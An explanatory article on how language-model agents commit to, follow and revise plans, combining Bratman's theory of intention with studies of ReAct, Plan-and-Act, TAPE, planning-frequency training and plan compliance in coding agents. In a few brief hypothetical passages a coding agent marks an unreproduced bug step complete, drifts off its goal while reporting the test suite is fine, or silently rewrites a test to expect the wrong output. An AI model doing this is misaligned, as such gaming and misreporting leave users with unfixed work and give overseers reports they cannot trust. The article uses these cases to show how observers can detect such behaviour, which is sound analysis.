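# Plan commitment, replanning and persistence in language-model agents

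## What would it mean for a language-model agent to be committed to a plan?

A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, sees the result, and chooses again. Such agents now write software, do research and handle office work, sometimes over thousands of steps. Most of them write plans. A plan is a set of steps, usually in order, for reaching a goal, which is the outcome the user asked for. Agents sometimes depart from their plans, follow them for too long, or end up working on something else. This matters to anyone who approves an agent's plan and then leaves it to work alone. People who plan normally intend to do what they have planned, and philosophers have long asked what that intention adds to the plan. Their account is fairly exact, and much of it can be turned into signs that an observer can look for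 in the record of an agent's work.

### The loop

Suppose a billing program prints the wrong month on invoices, and a user asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent writes a plan with four steps: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a failing test, patch the code, and rerun tests to check the patch. This is close to the usual plan for fixing a bug. Several widely used agents have a version of it in their standing instructions, according to *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21,120 runs of one programming agent.

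The model only turns text into more text. The scaffold, the ordinary program around the model, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working directory and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these passes.

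On each pass, the model has access only to its context. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the scaffold resends the history every time, including the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. For a plan made at step 2 to affect step 50, something in the context at step 50 must convey it, unless training has already given the model the same habits. When the context nears its size limit, the scaffold compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at this point. A plan could be lost in the same way, since it is usually made early.

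A trajectory is the full record of an agent's outputs, actions and results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence in it. The model writes the stated plan and the final report, while the scaffold logs the tool calls as they happen. If the invoice agent reports that it reproduced the bug, the log will show whether a test ever ran.

### What a written plan does to the next action

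Recording a plan normally has no mechanical effect on what an agent does next. Codex has a planning tool, update_plan, and AGCodex's *plan_tool.rs*, a file from an offshoot of the Codex code, shows what happens when the model calls it. The model submits a list of steps, each marked pending, in progress or completed. The program parses the list, passes it on for the user's screen, and returns the words "Plan updated" to the model. The tool's description allows only one step in progress at a time, but the function that handles the call does not check this or compare the agent's next command with the list. Its programmer commented that the function "doesn't do anything useful" apart from giving the model a structured way to record a plan. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched the tool off by default in a change of 31 August 2026.

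The invoice agent could therefore write its four steps and then patch the code straight away, and no error would result. Liu and colleagues call the plan "advisory and without enforcement". It can still affect the model's output because it is in the context, but it competes with file contents, error messages and everything else added since.

Goals, plans and intentions need to be distinguished. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, an early design for a planning machine, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) distinguish a plan as a recipe, which an agent merely knows about, from a plan the agent has adopted. A repair manual contains plans only in the first sense. An intention is a settled aim that guides later reasoning and resists being reconsidered without cause. A model that lists four steps because its prompt asked for a list has produced a recipe, but whether it has adopted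 that plan depends on what happens afterwards.

### What intentions do

The standard account of commitment to a plan comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) starts by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that thinking takes time, and the moment of action is often a bad time to do it, so it helps to decide earlier, when there is less hurry. The other is that deciding early helps people coordinate with each other and coordinate their own activities.

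In Bratman's example, a traveller intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and so has to work out how to get to the airport. This intention also combines with the traveller's other intentions to rule out some options. The traveller can't take the afternoon limousine because they plan to see an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and the traveller weighs cost against speed only for those two. Meanwhile, they don't reconsider the decision to fly home. If they reconsidered it every hour, the intention would save no thought and nobody could rely on it.

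Bratman sets limits on this persistence. An agent who comes to believe that the planned act is impossible must reconsider, while a further reason in favour of the plan normally prompts no reconsideration. Between these lie cases such as that of someone on the way to the theatre who finds that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is also playing. The philosopher Donald Davidson had likened an intention to an interim report, which an agent has no general reason to act on once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that it can be reasonable to go on to the theatre even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the quartet, since the time and effort of comparing may outweigh the gain. People usually rely on habits of reconsidering rather than deliberating about whether to deliberate, and the fair way to judge such a habit is by its long-run results.

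The 1988 design implements this with a filter, which discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override, which lets some of those options through for further consideration. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the tube in a dead display. If Rosie finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering her plan is well worthwhile. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, and spends a long time establishing that repair is slightly better than replacement, she would have done better to replace it. No setting of the override avoids both wasted reconsideration and missed opportunities, because reducing one increases the other. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that the override has to take much less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from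 scratch every time.

Which raises an awkward possibility for language models, because they can produce a new plan in seconds. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out what follows if replanning becomes free. In Tewari's model the advantage of repairing a damaged plan over replacing it is

$$\varphi(d) = [c_P - c_R(d)] - \Delta(d) + \sigma n\,[\delta_P - \delta_R(d)]$$

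where $d$ is the share of the plan that the damage reaches, $c_P$ and $c_R$ are the costs of replanning and of repair, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the repaired plan falls short of the best fresh one. The last term covers everyone who relies on the old plan: $n$ is the number of actions in it, the two $\delta$ terms measure how far each kind of revision moves the plan per action, and $\sigma$ is the price others pay per unit of change. Set both $c_P$ and $\sigma$ to zero and what remains is $-c_R(d) - \Delta(d)$, which is negative for any damage at all. Without other people to inconvenience, the agent should throw the damaged plan away.

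The algebra is fine, but the model assumes that a successful replan finds the best plan available. A language model's second plan may be worse than its first, or just different. Replanning can also disrupt the agent's own work. If the invoice agent switches approach halfway through a patch, it has to deal with its half-finished edits, and after compaction it may have to rely on a summary alone to know why it made them. The agent therefore still needs the coordination among its own activities that Bratman describes, even when deliberation is quick. Quick deliberation does weaken the argument from limited time, so an agent that replans often is not irrational on that ground alone.

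### Four tests

Each role that Bratman gives to intentions implies a prediction about behaviour. Persistence implies two, because an agent should keep an intention through some changes and revise or drop it in response to others.

- *Does the plan survive irrelevant distraction?* While looking for the date code, the invoice agent opens a file with a note asking someone to tidy up the logging. An experimenter can plant the note in some runs and leave it out of others, then see whether the actions differ.
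- *Does it give way to relevant evidence?* The agent discovers that the code is correct and the wrong month comes from the customer database. Patching the date function would now be a mistake, however faithful to the plan.
- *Does it exclude conflicting actions?* An agent that means to reproduce the bug first should leave the date function alone until it has done so, because an early edit may remove the very fault the test should expose.
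- *Does it lead to further steps?* "Reproduce the bug" is not a command anyone can run. The agent has to learn how the project runs its tests, make up a sample invoice and write the test. If the item on the list never produces any such work, it is idle.

The first two tests are informative only when used together, because an agent that ignores everything passes the first and one that reacts to everything passes the second.

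An agent may also act in the planned order only because it would have done so anyway, a problem most obvious in the third test. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the plan to put patching the bug before reproducing it, agents running on Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still reproduced the bug first. Under the usual plan, the same behaviour would have counted as following the plan. A good test therefore changes the plan and checks whether the agent's actions change with it.

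### Where commitment could lie

If an agent passes all four tests, its steadiness might come from any of several parts of the system, and those parts fail in different ways.

One candidate for what commits an agent to a plan is the scaffold's control flow. Anthropic's developer documentation describes hooks, small functions that run before a tool call and can block it, in which case the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. A suitable hook could prevent the invoice agent from editing the date function until a reproduction test had run. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats this kind of control as the engineering counterpart of commitment, in the form of a guarded pipeline that continues through checked steps unless something triggers reconsideration. Designs that fix the whole plan before the first action are better suited to this than designs that have the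 model reason afresh before each action. Such commitment is dependable, but it reveals little about the model because it would remain if the model were swapped for another.

An agent's commitment to a plan could also lie in the text in its context. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* has the agent keep its plan in a file, written for a reader with no memory of earlier plans, and reread the instructions for such plans whenever they have dropped out of context. This kind of commitment isn't very durable, because it depends on the agent reading the plan and acting on it. An experimenter can test whether the text controls the agent's behaviour by changing the plan midway, for example from "reproduce, then patch" to "patch, then reproduce", and checking whether the agent follows the new order.

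The last candidate is the model itself, where commitment could lie in either the weights or the activations. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every task. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan altogether, most Devstral-small runs still went through finding, reproducing, patching and validating, with some other steps in between. This is a kind of persistence, but it looks more like a professional habit than an intention to fix these invoices. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular context, and they could in principle hold an aim specific to the task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which action a model favours as its reasoning text grows, and finds that the choice typically settles around the middle of the text, after six changes of preference on average. But this concerns only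 the next action. For an aim to last over fifty steps, the model has to reconstruct it on each pass from whatever the context then holds, so commitment in the activations is hard to distinguish from commitment in the text.

### When the reproduction test will not run

Suppose the invoice agent reaches its second step, writes a test, runs it, and gets an error because a software package is missing. Trouble at this step is fairly common. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) cites an analysis of agents' execution traces by Ceka and colleagues, which found that reproducing bugs was a weak point. The error is also easy to misread, because a reproduction test is supposed to fail while the bug is still there. This test failed before it reached the bug. An agent that sees "failed" and marks the step complete has followed the wording of its plan without finding out whether the test reproduces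 the bug.

A committed agent treats the error as a new problem to solve in carrying out its plan. It installs the package, or looks up how the project normally runs its tests, and tries again, leaving the date function alone in the meantime. In their lecture slides on practical reasoning, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) say that one mark of intention is that agents track whether their attempts succeed and are inclined to retry when they fail.

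Suppose the machine has no network connection, so the agent cannot get the package. The agent now has reason to believe that it cannot reproduce the bug this way, and Bratman says reconsideration is obligatory in that case. It might sensibly call the date function directly from a short script that does not need the package. If that also fails, it might write a patch based on reading the code and tell the user that the fix is untested. The goal stays the same in both cases, but the agent needs to revisit the fourth step, which relied on a test that no longer exists. Cariani distinguishes deciding whether to reconsider an intention from deciding how to revise the rest of the plan afterwards, and an agent can make the first decision well but still make mistakes in the second.

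Perseveration would be running the same install command a tenth time, still with no network. The second attempt may look just like commitment. Perseveration and commitment differ in whether anything has changed between attempts that could make the next one succeed, and whether the agent has already seen evidence that nothing has. Liu and colleagues found similar behavior in real runs, where models wrote incorrect reproduction tests and then kept patching and failing them. With no plan in the prompt, the same models skipped reproduction and produced correct patches, although the researchers suspect the models may have seen some of those solutions in training.

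Drift can start from the same missing package. The agent upgrades the project's other packages, which breaks some unrelated tests. It repairs those, reorganises the test configuration, and reports that the test suite is in good order. Each action is a plausible response to the one before, but the agent's goal has changed, and the invoices still show the wrong month. Counting departures from the plan will not reliably detect drift, because an agent can leave its plan while still pursuing its goal, as the agent with the short script did. Another agent might complete all four steps in order and still have drifted, because it rewrote the test to expect the wrong month without saying so.

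## Should an agent plan once, or replan as it goes?

When the invoice agent found that it could not install a missing package, it needed a different plan. Replanning means changing or replacing the rest of a plan while carrying it out, and whether an agent does this depends partly on how its scaffold uses the model. In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes the whole plan before the first action. In interleaved planning, the model reasons before each action, so the plan can change at any point. Other designs fall between these two and differ mostly in what triggers replanning.

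### Reasoning between actions

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known interleaved design in *ReAct* to fix a fault in each of two existing ways of prompting a model. A model that wrote out its reasoning without looking anything up could invent a fact early on and build the rest of its answer on it. A model that only issued actions could lose track of where it was. In a text game set in a house, for example, the model failed to register that a pepper shaker was not in the sink and kept producing actions that made no sense.

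ReAct lets the model choose between acting and thinking. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the environment accepts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A thought from $\mathcal{L}$ is added to the context, where it can influence whatever comes next, but it doesn't change the environment. A plan in ReAct is therefore another piece of text in the context, and replanning is not a separate event, because any thought may restate, extend or contradict the plan.

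In ReAct, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action for question answering, but let it decide when to write one for tasks that needed many actions. Later researchers often treat ReAct as a design that always plans, which is true only for question answering.

The results, from a 2022 model called PaLM-540B, were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. ReAct did best on a fact-checking test, scoring 60.9%, against 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. The researchers also read 200 of the HotpotQA trajectories. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors explained 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone.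 In one frequent error, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, even though it could replan at every step.

It is also unclear how much of ReAct's early success came from interleaving. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the gains on household tasks to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled those tasks. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, worsened the results.

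### Writing the whole plan first

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) had models plan before they started solving, though it studied reasoning problems rather than agents. When models reasoned step by step without examples, they made calculation errors, left out steps and misunderstood the problem. The new prompt told the model to divide the problem into smaller subtasks, then carry them out in order. On ten sets of problems, it did better than earlier prompts that used no examples.

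Nothing triggers a new plan in this design, and the paper that introduced it left plan refinement to future work. Planning once is sensible for an arithmetic problem, where all the facts are available at the start. But the invoice agent can't learn that the package is missing until it tries to run the test, however carefully it plans.

### Calling the planner back

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) separately trained two copies of a model, a planner and an executor. They thought that a single model struggled to keep track of a strategy while working out which button to press. In one example, the user asks to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The planner writes two steps: go to the list of contributors, then identify the top one and follow them. The executor turns the current step into a click or some typing.

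The planner cannot name the contributor at the start because it has not seen the list. In the full design, it writes a new plan after every action by the executor, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions. Once the executor opens the list, the planner adds the contributor's name to the plan. The plan therefore also serves as a memory, which matters for an agent that discards old web pages to save space in its context.

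Erdogan and colleagues tested replanning on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites. It raised the success rate of their best executor from 43.63% to 53.94%, or about 17 more tasks, and that of an executor with no special training from 29.63% to 44.24%. But a poor plan was worse than none, since their best executor succeeded on only 23.63% of tasks when paired with an untrained planner, compared with 36.97% for an executor trained to work without a plan.

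The experiment compared only planning once and replanning after every action, so these figures do not show that every action is the right interval. Some of the gain may come from the replanning planner's extra training on examples of replanning, and some from the plan's use as a memory. Erdogan and colleagues call the constant replanning inefficient and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

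Using a diagnosis to trigger replanning takes less compute. In *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), a supervisor module assesses the result of the executor's actions and gives the planner a reason to continue or revise. The planner is instructed to write a new plan if the reason is a fundamental problem, such as a wrong approach or a missing prerequisite. If the supervisor judges well, the planner would write a new plan for the missing package but not for an untidy log file.

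### Comparing the world with the plan's predictions

*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) made the trigger for replanning more exact. It addresses tasks in which one mistake can make the task impossible to complete. In Sokoban, a puzzle about moving boxes onto targets, the player can push a box but not pull it, so pushing one against the wrong wall may make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent can make such a mistake either by choosing a bad action, called a planning error, or by choosing a good action and then outputting a different one, called a sampling error.

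In TAPE, the model writes several plans, including the state it expects after each action. The system merges matching states to combine the plans into a branching graph, and the model estimates how much of the budget each action will use and the value of each ending. A conventional optimisation program then picks the best path that fits the budget. The agent follows that path under constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to the chosen action. After each action, TAPE compares the actual state with the predicted one and builds a new graph only if they differ.

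The mathematics shows why Jeong and colleagues care about both kinds of error. Call an action viable if the goal is still reachable after it. Let $\epsilon_p$ be the chance of a planning error at each step and $\epsilon_s$ the chance of a sampling error. Let $\delta_b$ be the chance that a sampling error ruins a viable choice and $\delta_r$ the chance that it rescues a bad one. For a task that needs at least $T$ steps, ReAct's chance of success is at most

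$$\big[(1-\epsilon_p)(1-\epsilon_s\delta_b)+\epsilon_p\epsilon_s\delta_r\big]^T$$

The toy simulation uses a planning error rate of $\epsilon_p = 0.25$ and a sampling error rate of $\epsilon_s = 0.20$. With those rates, and assuming $\delta_b = 0.5$ and $\delta_r = 0.2$, the limit on the chance of success over ten steps is about 2%. If a written plan halves the sampling errors, the limit rises only to about 4%, because the planning errors remain. TAPE eliminates the sampling errors, so a step fails only if all the candidate actions in the graph are bad. With two candidates per step, the formula becomes $(1-0.25^2)^{10}$, or about 52%.

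That last figure assumes that the candidates fail independently and that the optimiser always finds the good one. Plans from one model probably share mistakes. In the Sokoban experiment, which used GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, the planning error was 50.7% for ReAct, 47.7% for a version of Plan-and-Act and 36.7% for TAPE. Two independent candidates at every step would have cut the error to about 25%. TAPE still solved far more of the puzzles, 46% compared with 17% for Plan-and-Act and 5% for ReAct.

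Without replanning, TAPE solved 38%, a drop of eight points. Each success rate has a standard error of about five points, so the drop is only moderate evidence that the mismatch check helps. Removing constrained decoding lowered the success rate by ten points. Some of TAPE's reliability therefore comes from the scaffold, which keeps the model on the chosen path until something unexpected happens.

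A mismatch is a good reason to replan, and on Bratman's account the agent is sometimes obliged to. But the check can miss a problem if the prediction is too vague. If the invoice agent's plan predicts only that the reproduction test will fail, a failure caused by the missing package will match the prediction. To catch the problem, the plan would have to predict the particular error message, or at least that the test would reach the date function.

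### What a new plan is worth

These designs settle the timing of replanning by rule. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat it as a decision with costs and benefits. At each step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t$ and an old plan $p_{t-1}$. It makes a choice $d_t$, which is 1 if it writes a new plan and 0 if it doesn't:

$$p_t = d_t\,\psi_\theta(p_t \mid c_t, p_{t-1}) + (1-d_t)\,p_{t-1}$$

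In the equation, $\psi_\theta$ stands for the model in its role as planner. The agent uses a new plan from $\psi_\theta$ if $d_t = 1$ and keeps the old one otherwise. In their agents, a single model does everything, and it sets $d_t = 1$ by beginning its output with a marker for a plan.

The benefit of switching is the planning advantage,

$$A_{plan}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t,p_t) - V(c_t,p_{t-1})\big]$$

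where $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from here on if it acts under a given plan. The average is over the new plans the model might write, some of which may be worse than the old one. The cost is

$$C_{plan} = C_{tokens} + C_{latency} + C_{noise}$$

The token term grows with the length of the plan, and the latency term accounts for the time spent writing it. The last term measures instability, which occurs when an agent keeps changing direction and undoing its own work. Paglieri and colleagues write it as $k_{noise}\, f_p\,(1-\bar{Q}_p)$, where $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans and $k_{noise}$ sets the scale. Frequent planning therefore adds little to this term if the plans are good.

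Suppose a correct fix by the invoice agent is worth 100 points, and each new plan subtracts 4 points for tokens and 1 for time. The agent replans at every step, so $f_p = 1$. Its plans have an average quality of 0.6, and $k_{noise}$ is 20. Instability then subtracts another $20 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 8$ points, for a total deduction of 13.

Suppose first that the agent has just learned that it has no network connection. Its old plan, which depends on the package, has a 20% chance of leading to a correct fix, while a new plan would have a 70% chance on average. Replanning therefore gains 50 percentage points, or 37 after subtracting the 13-point penalty for replanning.

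Suppose instead that the test runs, reproduces the bug and points to the faulty line. The old plan has an 85% chance of success, and a new one would have 87%. Replanning gains only these 2 points and loses 11 overall. It would still lose 6 if we ignored tokens and time. Tewari's model gave a different result because its planner was perfect. With a planner of quality 0.95, the loss from instability falls to 1 point, and replanning at every step becomes worthwhile again if we ignore tokens and time.

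One weakness of the account is that its terms overlap. If a bad new plan sends the agent backwards, that already lowers the value of acting under the new plan, so the cost of instability may count the same harm twice. Paglieri and colleagues use this cost to explain why too much planning might hurt and then look for signs of it in behaviour, but they do not calculate it.

### How often to plan

The experiments used two games. One, Crafter, is a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. The other is a graph-search task in which the agent moves between connected points towards a target and can see only the connections nearby. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, played each game from 100 starting points. In some runs it wrote only actions, without planning. In others it wrote a new plan every $k$ steps, for values of $k$ from 1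 upwards.

In both games the model did best at an intermediate frequency. The Crafter results, together with those of the smaller models that Paglieri and colleagues trained later, were:

| Model | Training for the game | When it planned | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 70B | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 70B | None | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
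| Llama 8B | Supervised | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Llama 8B | Supervised | Its own choice | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Llama 8B | Reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Llama 8B | Reinforcement only | Its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Llama 8B | Supervised, then reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 8B | Supervised, then reinforcement | Its own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Compared with never planning, planning every four steps raised the 70B model's reward by about a tenth and used twenty times as many tokens. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the gain in reward.

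The graph-search task suggests one reason why constant planning does poorly. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often an agent returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, which suggests that each new plan tended to undo the one before. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. A written plan seems to steady the agent's behaviour, as long as the agent keeps it for a few steps. Bratman claims roughly this benefit for intentions, although here the steadiness may come entirely from the text in the context. The researchers point out that constant planning also fills the context with more text, which may hurt results by drawing attention away from what matters.

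The best planning frequency varied with the model and the task. In Crafter, Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its built-in reasoning switched off, did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for reasoning. Paglieri and colleagues describe the peak at intermediate frequencies as a consistent trend, but in the graph search Gemini did best when it never planned or planned about once. They explain that the task was too easy to need a plan, which seems likely.

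This finding is compatible with the success of replanning after every action in Plan-and-Act. Plan-and-Act compared constant replanning only with a single plan made at the start, so a moderate frequency might have done better still. Its planner had also trained on replanning, which should reduce the harm from instability. And a web page often reveals something the planner could not have known, such as the contributor's name, whereas a few steps across open ground in Crafter may reveal very little.

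### Training a model to choose

An agent would do better to replan when it has reason to than at fixed intervals. Paglieri and colleagues first told models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan always or never. So they trained the 8B model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. It then played the game itself and learned by reinforcement, which strengthened whatever behaviour earned more reward.

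The resulting agent scored 0.387, slightly more than the 70B model's best of 0.379, with 85% fewer tokens. Unlike the 70B model, though, it had been trained on the game. A better comparison is an 8B agent that went through the same two stages with the plans removed from its training examples, which scored 0.298. Both agents learned from the same recorded actions, so the difference comes from the plans.

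Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the skill. Without the imitation stage, an agent free to plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of an agent that never planned, and it wrote more than 10,000 tokens per game. Early penalties for excessive planning also failed, because agents often stopped planning altogether. After the researchers removed the penalties, the agents gradually planned less often and more briefly.

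A second model, GPT-5 mini, used the records of 100 games to judge whether the agent had also become better at knowing when to keep a plan. The fully trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, compared with 16% after supervised training alone. It replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, compared with 35%. Both improvements are modest. By these figures, about two fifths of the fully trained agent's plans were neither completed in time nor replaced for a good reason. The judge's instructions also counted a new plan as justified if the old one was already complete, so the 41% is an imperfect measure of how the agent responded to changed circumstances.

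The trained agent also followed plans written by people. Given instructions such as "Go east and look for iron", it collected a diamond and so completed Crafter, which no agent did on its own. This took about 20 attempts, so it shows that steering can work but not how often. It also suggests that the agent's behaviour depended on the plan in its context, since a different plan led to different behaviour. People could not steer an agent this well after supervised training alone.

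When Paglieri and colleagues later added a small penalty for the tokens in a plan, agents planned less but scored about the same. The researchers suspect that practice had moved some of the planning into the model's weights. If so, an experienced agent may need few written plans for familiar work, but people would then have less to read and edit.

### Newer models and ordinary computer work

The Llama models are old and the environments are games, so the exact frequencies probably don't matter much now. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested much stronger models, comparing ReAct with a design they call Plan-Act. In Plan-Act, a planner sets one subgoal at a time and an actor pursues it. When the actor finishes or runs into difficulty, it returns control to the planner, which sets a new subgoal.

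The choice between ReAct and Plan-Act made almost no difference for ordinary computer work. On 361 desktop tasks in programs such as spreadsheets and email, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 79.5% of the time with ReAct and 79.7% with Plan-Act. The corresponding figures were 81.2% and 80.9% for GPT-5.6-sol, and 74.6% and 74.5% for Kimi K3. Results for individual programs varied more, but neither design had a general advantage.

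The designs still performed somewhat differently on games. With GPT-5.6-sol in both roles, Plan-Act solved 79.4% of Sokoban attempts, against 83.8% for ReAct. On MiniGrid, a set of small navigation puzzles, the two scored nearly the same. A separate planner raised the weaker GPT-5.6-terra's MiniGrid score from 31.4% to 41.7%, but barely raised its Sokoban score. Dividing up the work may help a model mainly when the whole job is too hard for it.

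Li and colleagues also paired strong planners with weaker actors, which is a common way to save money. The strong model working alone with ReAct beat the pair using Plan-Act for all four pairs in every set of games. TAPE did not keep its large lead. It did worse than Plan-Act in every pair on MiniGrid, and on Sokoban it did better in two pairs and worse in two. The original TAPE experiments added tight limits that made mistakes hard to undo, so the method may still be useful where an agent gets only one chance.

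This evidence does not show how often a current model should plan, because Li and colleagues compared ways of organising the work and did not vary how often the planner ran. It also does not cover coding agents. The new default for Codex's planning tool might mean that current models gain little from a separate list, but a default setting is weak evidence about performance.

The clearest lesson from the newer models is that an agent may be able to replan but fail to recognize when it should. Li and colleagues gave the actor impossible subgoals, so that it should have handed control back to the planner. GPT-5.6-sol did so in its first response only 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added a few relevant facts about the state of the game, the rate rose to 94.5%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. The model could evidently ask for a new plan but had misread the board.

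Such misreadings were common even when the same model played both roles. When the planner and actor were asked separately about the same screenshot, they disagreed about some relevant fact in 26.5% of handovers if both were Claude Opus 5, and in 41.6% if both were GPT-5.6-sol. Replacing the screenshots with text reduced these rates to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the disagreement came from reading images. Coding agents work mainly with text, so they may have this problem less often. An actor could also misread the state while following its subgoal. Of the trajectories in which the actor followed every subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one such disagreement.

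## Do agents carry out the plans they are given or have written?

An agent can depart from its plan without replacing it, for example by skipping a step, changing the order of steps, or doing something useful that the plan didn't mention. Researchers have counted such departures in tens of thousands of runs, some with plans that people wrote into the agent's instructions and others with plans the model wrote. The counts are hard to interpret because a departure can be an improvement, and an agent's actions can match a plan that has no influence on them.

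### Scoring a run against a given plan

Liu and colleagues ran the largest study of plans given to agents. They tested four models, all from 2025 or shortly before, in a coding agent called SWE-agent, which had to fix real bugs reported on GitHub. The standard plan had four phases: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. The researchers also tried seven variations. They removed the plan altogether, left out reproduction or validation, added a step for running the project's existing tests or for summarising the changes, moved patching ahead of reproduction, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

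A program assigned each action to a phase, such as navigation for reading files. A new test counted as reproduction if the agent wrote it before first editing the application, and as validation if it came later. When two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program.

Each run then received a compliance score, the geometric mean of three parts:

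$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ measures coverage, the share of planned phases that occur at least once. $POC$ measures order. Counting only the first occurrence of each phase, it is the length of the longest series of phases in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. $PPF$ measures fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of other kinds of activity the agent added.

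Suppose the invoice agent writes its failing test before looking at the code, then navigates, patches and validates. It covers all four phases and adds nothing, so $PPC$ and $PPF$ are both 1. Reproducing, patching and validating are in the right order, but navigating comes late, so $POC$ is 3/4. The score is $0.75^{1/3}$, or about 0.91. If the agent instead reads the code, patches it and stops, it completes two of the four phases in order, so $PPC$ and $POC$ are both 1/2. It still adds nothing, so $PPF$ is 1 and the score is about 0.63.

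The scoring has some odd consequences. Skipping a phase lowers an agent's score twice, for coverage and for order. An agent that completes the whole plan and also runs the project's existing tests scores only about 0.93, though running them is good practice. Because only the first occurrence of each phase counts, an agent that goes through the four phases once and then spends a hundred steps patching and testing without progress still scores 1.

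### How four models treated the standard plan

Devstral-small nearly always went through all four phases in order, and lost marks mainly for taking steps outside the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (its fidelity was 0.99), but it left phases out or changed their order. Adding a closing summary to the plan hardly changed the three models' scores, which then averaged about 0.9 for Devstral-small, 0.8 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 for GPT-5 mini.

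DeepSeek-R1 complied least, but its results are hard to use. When the plan included the summary step, it produced malformed tool requests in 413 of the 497 tasks, which ended many of the runs.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs where they fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in runs where it failed. GPT-5 mini also followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which agents are more likely to fail to fix. Because difficulty can affect both compliance and success, a correlation between them is weak evidence about whether following the plan helps. Changing the plan is a better test.

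All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose habits already resembled the plan. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan least. Without it, they mostly read the code, patched it and stopped. So a plan can help an agent a good deal even when the agent carries out only part of it.

Without a plan, each model also fixed some bugs that it had missed with one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan three times and set aside the bugs whose outcome varied, which left 4, 16, 4 and 7 bugs, respectively.

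An incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed notably fewer bugs when the plan omitted the reproduction phase, probably because they then reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, which it relies on to catch its own bad patches. But DeepSeek-V3 lost little in that setting, and DeepSeek-R1 again had trouble with tool requests, so the evidence is strongest for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini.

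Adding sensible steps to a plan could also hurt performance. When the plan began with running the project's existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 tended to get caught up in the long output and in repairing the test environment, and fixed fewer bugs.

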